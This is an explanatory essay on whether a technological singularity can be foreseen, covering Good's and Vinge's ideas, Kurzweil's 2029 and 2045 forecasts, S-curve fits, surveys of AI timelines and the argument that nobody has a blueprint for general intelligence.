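# Whether an AI singularity can be foreseen, and what signs would show a takeoff approaching

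## What a singularity would be, and what it would mean to foresee one

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines that exceed human intelligence make technical progress so fast that earlier forecasts no longer hold. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and AI researchers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Some have predicted a date for it, and others think it will never come. One sceptical view is that nobody can foresee a singularity around 2050 because nobody has a constructive blueprint for general intelligence, meaning a plan of which parts a generally intelligent system needs and how to build and join them. Whether that view is right depends a good deal on what "singularity" means and what counts as foreseeing one, and people who argue about it tend to shift between several meanings of both.

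### Where the idea comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a sensible value, usually because it becomes infinite. John von Neumann, a mathematician and computing pioneer, seems to have been the first to apply the word to history. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating pace of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", but the remark does not concern intelligent machines.

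The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever, and argued that it would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a San Diego mathematician who also wrote science fiction, later applied the word "singularity" to this argument. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* dates his first use of the term to the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, treated greater-than-human intelligence as the essence of the singularity, which he described as the point where old models of the world must be discarded.

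Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats people at all such activities also beats them at designing machines. It can therefore build a better machine than people could, that machine can do the same, and so on. People need to make only the first one. Good declined to speculate about what follows, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

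Good's argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be and how long each would take to build. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes a case in which each generation improves by only half as much as the last one did. A system that starts at 1 goes to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. Each machine still builds a better one, as Good's argument requires, but the system never reaches 2, so there is no explosion.

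Walsh's other main objection is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. He pointed out that neural networks had become far better at recognising speech, but human researchers had done all the work of improving the learning algorithms. The objection is weaker against Good, whose machine surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity and so, by definition, at improving learning algorithms. It is stronger against a looser claim, common in later writing, that an AI roughly as capable as a person would soon improve itself far beyond human ability.

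### Three senses of the word

The word "singularity" had many uses by the 2000s, and *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine. Three differences among them matter most for forecasting: whether some quantity goes to infinity at a finite date, whether prediction fails past some horizon, and whether increases in machine intelligence lead to further increases. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

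A quantity must grow faster than exponentially to reach infinity at a finite date. Something that doubles every two years grows without limit, but its size on any given date is finite. If the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Walsh illustrates the difference with the functions 2<sup>t</sup>, which is finite for every t, and 1/(1−t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. He adds that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

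World population provides a good example that doesn't involve AI. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an explosive growth curve to 24 population estimates covering about two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. Time reported when the paper came out that von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite. The curve still matched the real figures until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. But it also implied that population would be doubling every five years by 2016, so anyone who checked could see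 by then that it had failed.

So the infinity was only a feature of the equation. Sandberg notes that few if any people in the AI debate find infinite progress plausible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improving AI, takes a similar view. As in physics, it treats an infinity as the point where the model must break down and something unmodelled must take over. A curve that goes to infinity may still describe the years before that point better than an exponential does, so it is a mistake to dismiss a technological singularity merely because nothing physical becomes infinite.

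The horizon sense is Vinge's. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their extrapolations led to minds whose thinking they could not follow. Prediction can also fail for much simpler reasons. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* sets the modern uses of the term beside the "singular points" that the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about. Something balanced on a watershed between two valleys will roll into one or the other because of a nudge too small to notice, and nobody can predict which, even though nothing becomes infinite and no machine is involved.

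A self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence need not reach infinity on any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a family of growth curves that outrun every exponential yet stay finite forever. Such a rise could also be predictable, because a forecaster who knew the curve could use it to estimate next year's capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), argued that the ideas of accelerating change, an event horizon and an intelligence explosion support one another in their modest forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Someone who uses smooth trends to say what technology will exist in 2099 is denying that there is an event horizon beyond which prediction fails, and is also denying that smarter machines would break the trend.

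It is clearer to use "intelligence explosion" for a series of AI systems that each design a more capable successor, with capability rising faster and faster, and "singularity" for the point where earlier forecasts stop working. An intelligence explosion is the usual proposed cause of a singularity, but the two ideas are separate.

### The stages on the way

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do about everything a human mind can do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) distinguishes it from what the philosopher John Searle called "strong AI", a machine that literally understands. Because AGI is defined by what a system can do, it could arrive without our knowing whether it understands. Writers define AGI differently, so a forecast of it is hard to use without the definition behind it.

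A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Wilks (2019), describes intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds". He concedes that this is vague, but the comparison with the *best* minds matters because a system could match an average person at everything and still fall far short of that standard.

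Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and they argue separately over whether it would be smooth or come in a jump. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who predicts a "slow takeoff" but still thinks an intelligence explosion very likely. He expects continuous change that eventually becomes extremely fast.

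Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which more capable AI systems help make better AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does everything, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. In this sense, it has already begun. AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation at the core of neural networks, and they help write the code for newer AI systems. Walsh's remark that only people improve the algorithms is therefore out of date. Recursive self-improvement alone is also poor evidence of a takeoff, since the term covers so many loops that fizzle out. A fast takeoff might not need it at all. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky has come to think ordinary improvement by human researchers could produce large enough leaps first.

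### What there is to foresee

Foreseeing a singularity could mean predicting its date, detecting its approach or predicting its aftermath. Some of these may be possible when others are not, as with volcanoes. Nobody can say years ahead when a given volcano will erupt, but instruments often pick up tremors and swelling ground in the weeks before, and geologists can map fairly well where the lava would go.

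A forecast date can be more precise than the evidence supports. Von Foerster's curve fit two millennia of data closely and had a margin of error of a few years, but the trend broke anyway. The margin assumed that growth would continue as before, so it covered only the uncertainty in fitting the curve. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 relied on trends in computer hardware and carries the same kind of risk.

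Vinge expected that as a singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas would become commonplace faster and faster. If no singularity were coming, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Yet he thought the event that triggered a singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

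Sandberg turns a sketch of Yudkowsky's into a small model of how that surprise could happen. The model holds human intelligence constant while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, as a + bt, from a very low start. People are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own, so the machine's *apparent* intelligence follows something more like e<sup>a+bt</sup>. An onlooker sees little change for a long time and then sees the machine pass quickly through the human range, though its underlying progress never sped up. If this is roughly how things work, public impressions are a poor guide to machine progress, and a test that could measure the straight line would have given warning all along. Such a test is hard to find. Walsh observes that even the shape of the curve depends on the scale, since exponential growth is a straight line when measured in logarithms.

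The case that the aftermath of a singularity would be unpredictable rests on an analogy with chess. Yudkowsky, stating the strong form of Vinge's view, writes that you would have to play at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move. That seems right, but an ordinary player facing Deep Blue could still predict with great confidence that they would lose. Some features of a world with superintelligence might be predictable in the same way, even if most of the detail is not.

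The judgement about 2050 is mainly about the date. A person could accept it and still think that the last two years before a takeoff would be full of warning signs.

The claim could also mean either that nobody foresees a singularity by 2050, which reports a lack of knowledge, or that there will be no singularity by then, which is a forecast and needs its own evidence. Walsh openly makes something close to this forecast. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but argued that a runaway was improbable even so, because of diminishing returns and limits on what computation can do. The lack of a blueprint for general intelligence supports the report of ignorance far more directly than the forecast, because somebody who has no idea how it works is badly placed to date its arrival or to rule it out. Müller makes the related point that someone who finds the case against a singularity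 compelling may still be wrong.

### How much a sign should move a belief

People can be more or less confident that a takeoff is near, and how far a piece of evidence should shift that confidence depends on its likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the evidence is if a takeoff is near than if it is not. "Near" needs a definite meaning, such as within five years.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that a takeoff is near, and a certain sign appears in 80% of cases where one is near and 40% of cases where it is not. In 1,000 situations that fit these beliefs, a takeoff is near in 100, and 80 of those show the sign. It is not near in the other 900, and 360 of those also show the sign. A takeoff is therefore near in 80 of the 440 situations with the sign, so seeing the sign raises the probability from 10% to about 18%. The calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio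 is 80/40, or 2, and multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2 gives 2 to 9.

A sign that appears before four takeoffs in five is weaker evidence than most people would expect, because it also appears 40% of the time when takeoff isn't near. To raise a 10% probability of takeoff to 50%, a sign would have to be nine times as likely when takeoff is near as when it isn't. The absence of the original sign is also informative. It has a probability of 20% if takeoff is near and 60% if not, a ratio of one third, so it would lower the 10% to under 4%. Several signs together can be stronger evidence, but only to the extent that they are independent, so two newspaper stories about the same laboratory result count as one sign.

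Evidence cannot change a probability of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. According to Gizmodo, Good, who did much to develop this style of reasoning, gave the existence of God a small positive probability for this reason, so that he could learn from new data. Anyone who treats the missing blueprint as proof that no takeoff can happen has set its probability to zero, so no new evidence could change their view.

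A sign's timing matters as well as its strength. Leading indicators move before the event they signal, as building permits do before construction, while lagging indicators move only afterwards, as unemployment often does in a recession. In a takeoff, the share of AI research done by AI systems should rise early, and growth of the whole economy would probably increase late. Late signs can be very hard to explain away, but they would come too late to be useful if a takeoff lasted only months. Early signs leave time to act, though many of them would also appear if progress later stalled.

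The 80% and the 40% in the example are invented. Nobody can look up such numbers for real signs, because no takeoff has ever happened, so people have to argue for them case by case. They are more likely to neglect the second number. For example, von Foerster's curve fitted two thousand years of data and pointed to infinite growth, even though no such growth was coming.

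## Vinge's and Kurzweil's dated forecasts

In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Good was giving odds, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement, though many others made similar forecasts. By 1993 the writer Charles Platt was complaining that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

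Vinge mentions Platt's complaint and answers it by giving calendar years for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He is a little bolder in his abstract, where he predicts that the technological means to create it will exist within thirty years, which would be 2023. The wider window has four years left, so it hasn't failed yet. His warning signs are easier to check now.

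### Vinge's signs in 2026

Vinge's main sign of an approaching singularity was automation replacing higher-level jobs. In 1993 he cited software for algebra and engineering drawings, which spared people low-level drudgery. In 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, much closer to what he had in mind. He also expected an ever smaller elite to do the truly productive work, leading eventually to "true technological unemployment". That has not happened on any large scale, and most people who want work still have it.

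Vinge based another sign, the faster spread of radical ideas, on his own impressions. Ideas that took decades to spread in the 1960s seemed to him to need about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He proposed no way to measure this, and almost any popular new technology would fit the sign, as AI does with more than a billion users four years after ChatGPT came out. His guess that other creative people would come to share science-fiction writers' trouble imagining the future is hard to test for the same reasons.

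None of this is strong evidence of a takeoff, because a long period of ordinary automation would also produce most of it. The automation of AI research best distinguishes the two cases, since Vinge's runaway depends on it.

Vinge's sign that no singularity was coming, a plateau in hardware, is more useful because it could clearly have appeared. At a 1992 workshop he describes, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which would have left the machines of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge expected the plateau in the early 2000s. The clock speeds of individual processors did stall at about that time, but engineers kept increasing computing power by running many processors in parallel. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reports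 in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. The absence of a plateau counts only somewhat in Vinge's favour, since human engineers could improve chips for decades without any machine ever surpassing them.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who exchange text messages with it will be unable to tell it from a person. He predicts the singularity for 2045, a date he first gave in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

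Both dates start from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to that book, assumes that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Those two assumptions give exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself rises. The curve he fits to twentieth-century machines is

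log<sub>10</sub> S = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 2023 the power of 3.4 comes to about 4.5, six times that is 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16, so $1,000 should have bought 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second.

That figure is also his estimate for a human brain. He estimates 10<sup>26</sup> for the whole human race, based on ten billion brains, and the curve reaches that level for $1,000 in 2049.

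The brain estimate is very uncertain. Kurzweil says in an interview about *The Singularity Is Near* that some estimates are 100 times lower. His appendix gives a figure 1,000 times higher for a simulation that captures the important behaviour of every neuron and connection. Putting these figures into the same formula moves the dates as follows.

| Calculations per second for one brain | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys ten billion brains |
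|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 2017 | 2044 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Kurzweil's choice) | 2023 | 2049 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 2031–32 | 2055 |

An error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate therefore moves the forecast date by only six to nine years. Critics who dispute that estimate are mostly challenging the wrong number, unless they also expect hardware growth to stop. Dettmers (2015) addresses both the brain and hardware. He compares a single neuron to a whole convolutional network, a type of neural network used on images, and draws on high-performance computing to argue that a singularity this century is unlikely.

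The growth rate matters much more. Kurzweil's 2005 formula implies that computing per dollar should have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. His later figure for that period is 11,200-fold, about twenty times smaller. That corresponds to a doubling every sixteen months, the rate he gives in 2024. In 2005 he put the doubling time at one year and still shrinking. At a steady sixteen months, a 1,000-fold increase takes about 13 years. If computing per dollar starts at the formula's 2005 value, grows 11,200-fold by 2023 and then keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 buys the computing power of ten billion brains in about 2073 instead of 2049.

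So his statement in the new book that "we have kept on schedule" is hard to accept for computing per dollar, the quantity he based the schedule on. Higher spending could make up some of the difference, because total computing matters more in the end than computing per dollar. But spending ten times as much brings the date forward by only four or five years.

### From computing power to a singularity

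The formula gives dates for amounts of computing, and a further argument is needed to get dates for events. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research project AI Impacts, reconstructs that argument. In this reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second by the early 2030s, and the world spends a trillion dollars (a billion times $1,000) on computing each year. Each year's new computers then add at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, about as much as all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, so a year's new computers add a billion times that amount.

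Kurzweil sets the singularity in 2045 and describes the machine intelligence created that year as "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". AI Impacts asks why the increase must be a billionfold. Doubling the world's thinking capacity every year in the early 2030s would seem disruptive enough, and Kurzweil says only that the change would not yet be profound enough. A billionfold increase might serve as an upper limit, by which something drastic should have happened, but it doesn't explain why the date should be 2045. His appendix doesn't quite support that date either, since its curve reaches 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second for $1,000 four years later.

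Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough without software, which he expected to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that he never converts this progress into years, so he hasn't shown that the software would be ready when the hardware was. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves also criticized this part of his argument.

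Developers built the strong AI systems of the 2020s with little help from brain scans, by training very large neural networks on very large amounts of data. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits cheap computing with finally making that old idea work. This supports his emphasis on hardware but counts against his account of how the software would arrive, so his 2029 forecast coming true would only partly support the reasoning behind the date.

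### What he kept in 2024

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 but changes the quantity attached to 2045, which makes the forecast harder to score. The 2005 version compares machine intelligence with that of all humanity, while the new one has people extending their own minds "many millions-fold" through links between the brain and computers in the cloud. Kurzweil had already written about a merger of people and machines in 2005.

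Kurzweil claims 86 percent accuracy on 147 predictions made since the 1990s, according to *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, a press profile. This is his own assessment, and many predictions of this sort can be scored generously. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that many of his bold predictions missed their dates and that his new book doesn't satisfactorily explain why. A LessWrong *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near* says he also cherry-picked trends, leaving out technologies that did not improve exponentially. One trend he did include, processor clock speed, stalled at about the time *The Singularity is Near* came out.

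Kurzweil's 2029 date nonetheless looks far better in late 2026 than most readers would have guessed in 2005. He also kept it for a quarter of a century, when he could easily have changed it. The case for 2045 is weaker because it depends on growth that has fallen behind his projection and on a threshold he never really justified.

### The S-curve objection

The physicist Theodore Modis has long argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Real growth tends to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then flattens out towards a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but he expects something to succeed today's chips, just as transistors took over when vacuum tubes reached their limits. *Three AI Futures*, published in Communications of the ACM, lists among the questionable assumptions behind his 2029 date that a new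 technology will be ready each time an old one saturates.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, tried to settle the matter with data. They took the cumulative number of famous AI systems for each year from 1950 to 2023 and fitted a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research:

L(t) = a<sub>0</sub> + Σ a<sub>i</sub> / (1 + e<sup>−(t − m<sub>i</sub>)/w<sub>i</sub></sup>)

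Here a<sub>i</sub> is the ceiling of a wave, m<sub>i</sub> is its midpoint and w<sub>i</sub> measures how stretched out it is. In the fit, the third wave, based on deep learning, has a midpoint in 2024 and a w of 4.33 years, and its growth is almost finished by 2040. A separate fit to counts of AI papers put the midpoint at about the same time and the end a few years earlier. The team concluded that the current wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 "if no fundamental technological innovation emerges", and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

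A fit like this can show very little before the curve bends, because a logistic well before its midpoint is almost exactly an exponential, and the data fix only a combination of the ceiling and the midpoint. With a w of 4.33 years, a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint ten years later give practically the same early curve. Ten years before the midpoint, the logistic is only 9 percent below the matching exponential, a gap that noisy data would easily hide.

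Jin and colleagues are in a better position than that, because on their account the data run almost to the midpoint and the curve has started to bend. A single exponential fits their series clearly worse than the three S-curves do. But they also tried a log-periodic power law, a formula that analysts use for financial bubbles and that breaks down at a finite critical date. It explains 99.95 percent of the variation in the total count, against 99.96 percent for the S-curves. The two are practically tied on a measure that penalises extra parameters, though the S-curves have much smaller percentage errors. So a curve that flattens out and one that heads for a mathematical singularity both fit the same 73 years of data very well.

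A more basic problem is that they counted famous systems, which gives the same weight to a system that barely improves on the last one as to a system that can do a researcher's job. If developers put their money into fewer, larger models, the count could grow more slowly while capability improved faster.

Rapid AI progress in 2026 does little to decide between the model and Kurzweil, because both predict it. Progress has not felt as if it were past its peak, but growth near the midpoint of an S-curve is close to a straight line, and the fitted third wave should still be running at about 92 percent of its top speed at the end of 2026. Nobody could detect so small a slowdown in a list of famous systems.

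The forecast's exception for fundamental innovations matters more. If AI keeps improving after 2040, the forecast's defenders can say that such an innovation started a fourth wave. An AI system that made one itself would be close to what people mean by an intelligence explosion. The model assumes this won't happen, which is the point in dispute, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate for 2050.

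### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Vinge and Kurzweil are two forecasters among many. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Expert predictions were often fifty years apart.

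Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasting. The first, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, fit the data poorly. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit better. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Vinge's forecast belongs in this group, since the midpoint of his range is 24 years after his essay.

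The most damaging result is that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts, which suggests that expertise added nothing. That makes sense, because people become good at forecasting when they soon learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years doesn't get that feedback.

The clustering is weaker evidence than it sounds. About two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year band. Armstrong and Sotala also found a similar pattern in the 15 predictions that had already failed, but only predictions for dates that had passed by 2012 could be in that group. The database also has a selection problem. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, which alone perhaps makes forecasts decades earlier, and that early dates are more likely to be published.

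These results justify very wide error bars on any single date, but they don't suggest that AI will be late. A forecaster in the habit of saying "twenty years" would give the same date whether AI was really five years away or a hundred. Kurzweil has at least kept to 2029, which was thirty years away when he first gave it and is now about three.

Armstrong and Sotala explain part of the difficulty by distinguishing grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from enough work and money, and people predict it fairly well, as the long run of Moore's law shows. Insight is progress that needs a new idea, and it is very hard to date. People who argue that "computers will match the brain, therefore AI" treat the whole problem as grind, usually without showing that no new ideas are needed. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture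 about prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close.

A proof found with AI settled the problem in November 2026. Fourteen years is not long for a problem that old, so the 2012 warning about predicting when insights will come is still sound. But the proof makes the distinction between insight and grind less clear. If a company can get new ideas by running more AI systems for longer, some of what used to be insight becomes grind, and forecasters could learn more from trends in computing than they could in 2012.

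## The argument that nobody has a blueprint for general intelligence

According to the blueprint argument, building a general intelligence depends on insights nobody has had yet, so nobody can predict when someone will work out how to do it. As an argument about 2050, it has four steps.

1. A singularity needs AGI.
2. People can build AGI only if they have a constructive blueprint for it.
3. Nobody has such a blueprint, and none is in sight by about 2050.
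4. So nobody can foresee a singularity around 2050.

The third step claims that nobody has a blueprint now and that nobody will find one in the next 24 years. The first claim is weaker evidence about 2050 than it seems. If a blueprint usually appears about five years before the machine it describes, nobody would have one in 2026 even if AGI were coming in 2035 or 2045. The lack of one would then be evidence only against AGI in the next five years or so. The gap may be longer, and the histories of flight and nuclear energy give some idea of how long it can be. But the argument still needs the second claim, which is a forecast.

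### Who has argued this, and for what date

The closest match for the date is a LessWrong post, *AGI by 2050 probability less than 1%*, which is about AGI and not a singularity. One objection in the discussion is that a few missing pieces don't justify so low a probability. The reply is that the missing pieces, such as working memory, are critical and that people are unaware of them. Spread evenly over the years from 2026 to 2050, a 1% probability is about one chance in 2,400 each year. To be that confident, someone would need to know a good deal about how quickly researchers find missing pieces, which can't be learned from a list of the pieces.

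In 2011, Allen and Greaves argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their case. Fast hardware needs software to match, and they saw three ways to get it: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent to a brain that people create from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely by 2045 because brain science advances irregularly and each level of the brain that researchers understand reveals a more complicated one below it. They called this the "complexity brake". Duplicating brains has a related problem, because even a good scan is not enough without knowing how the scanned parts behave. They rejected the third way because AI research seemed far from its goal and did not seem to be speeding up.

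Developers took that third way. In 2012, a year after the article, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AI Impacts pointed out that Allen and Greaves called progress slow and the distance long but measured neither. Without those measurements, nobody can tell whether progress is too slow to cover the distance by a particular year.

In a 2017 article for Project Syndicate, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called AGI a pipe dream. The only reason she gave was that it was "simply too difficult to master". She added that it might come one of these days, but certainly not in our foreseeable future.

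The computer scientist Erik Larson wrote in a 2021 book that "no one has the slightest clue how to build an artificial general intelligence", as quoted in Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Larson called the future of AI a scientific unknown and did not conclude that AGI won't come.

Larson named one missing piece, abduction, the mixture of intuition and guesswork that people use to arrive at an explanation, and complained that nobody was working on it. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that neglect is the problem. They argue that AI researchers are opportunists, and that some would have pursued abduction if it produced results. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) cites work on abductive reasoning from 1993 onwards, so researchers had not neglected it as badly as Larson thought.

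### Does a singularity need AGI?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a singularity would require AGI, which most writers take for granted. They reason that a singularity would need an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself. At least in the early stages, that AI would need people's help to achieve a series of very complex goals. To get that help, it would have to communicate persuasively, and only an AGI could do that.

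The need for persuasion seems a weak reason, because AI companies are already trying to build better AI and pay large sums for anything that helps. A machine with a good idea for a learning algorithm would not have to talk them into trying it. It also would not need every human ability. Boden may be right that machines can't respond fittingly when an elderly person talks about painful memories, but a system could fail at this completely and still design its own successor.

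AI systems in 2026 do a growing share of AI research but remain worse than people at many other things. Nobody knows how narrow a system could be and still keep the process going, since research draws on many skills, including a sense of which results matter. The argument's first step would be easier to defend if it required only AI that can do AI research. But that change would weaken the second step, because an automated researcher may be easier to build than a machine that can do everything a human mind can.

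### Building without a blueprint

A blueprint can be a plan of the finished thing or a recipe for a process that produces it. The second step sounds obvious to anyone thinking of bridges, because engineers have a plan and know what each part will do before they build it. But people often have the recipe without the plan. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anybody knew what yeast was.

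Evolution is the standard example of a process that produced intelligence without a plan or any understanding. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that people should therefore be able to produce it too, since they can use blind trial and error and also think ahead. He allowed centuries for this, so his argument does not support a date like 2050.

Sceptics reply that evolution needed a vast amount of trial and error. It took at least three and a half billion years to get from the first cells to people. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a catalogue of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, includes the claim that evolution's computation would be difficult to replicate. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) notes that genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by mutating candidate designs and keeping the best ones, are good at adjusting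 a structure they are given but don't come up with new structures by themselves.

Evolution proves that a blueprint isn't necessary for intelligence, but it gives almost no evidence of how long it takes to manage without one. Any species that wonders how hard it is to evolve intelligence must already have evolved it, so people would see the same success on Earth whether it happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion.

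Copying a brain is another way to build general intelligence without understanding how it works. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replies to Allen that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's answer is that a simulation also requires knowing how the parts behave, and they are right that a map of a brain would not run by itself. But knowing how a neuron behaves requires much less understanding than knowing how a mind works, so Cannon is right that people could copy a brain without a full science of cognition.

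Alan Turing proposed something closer to what developers do. In 1950, in the paper that introduced his test, he suggested building a simpler machine, more like a child's mind, and educating it, rather than trying to program an adult mind. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the pupil. He also compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped the search would be faster.

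The makers of a large neural network choose an architecture, which determines how its artificial neurons connect, and an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. The connections start with random strengths. A procedure called gradient descent then compares the network's output with the correct answer and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes down how the finished network should translate French or find a bug in a program. Researchers have to investigate afterwards how it does these things, often with limited success.

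Erden counts this opacity as a serious defect, and it is one for anyone who has to rely on such a system. It is also the best evidence against the second step, because it shows that people can build capable systems without a plan of their parts.

Chalmers added that it matters for a singularity whether the method of producing intelligence is *extendible*, meaning easy to improve in a way that yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction needs no blueprint, but it is not extendible, because parents can't refine it to make each generation cleverer than the last. Copying brains may not be extendible either, but Chalmers thought that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are. If one of those methods produces a machine as capable as its makers, the machine can improve the method in turn, and nobody needs a plan of the finished mind at any stage.

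So far, developers have repeatedly built more capable neural networks by making them larger, training them on more data and improving the training objectives. But a method can keep producing gains for twenty years and then stop, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to lead to general intelligence.

Some believers in a singularity have been too relaxed about the lack of a blueprint. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's future, quotes Vinge as writing in 1983 that the technical route to a singularity "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". But the route matters a great deal for predicting a date, because different routes could take ten years or two hundred. The study contrasts Vinge's view that a transformation is inevitable with Bostrom's more cautious view that it depends on current trends continuing and superintelligence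 being feasible, both of which Bostrom thinks likely but not guaranteed.

### Can mathematics rule out a blueprint?

Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and that a singularity is therefore impossible too. This is a much stronger claim than the blueprint argument needs. They say the only way to engineer AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how they behave. In their view, nobody can build such a model for a complex system like the brain.

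Landgrebe and Smith count things like the weather and the stock market as complex systems. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features they give for such systems. For example, the system's parts and boundaries change over time, a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and small differences at the start can become large ones later. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and think that even the general intelligence of a crow is out of reach. They say that proving them wrong would require mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus. The book's second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps the same core argument.

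Rapaport, a computer scientist, objects that they have not proved an impossibility. They argue that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model, but their conclusion follows only if no other type could exist. He also notes that the complex systems textbook they rely on rejects the idea that such systems are inherently incomprehensible.

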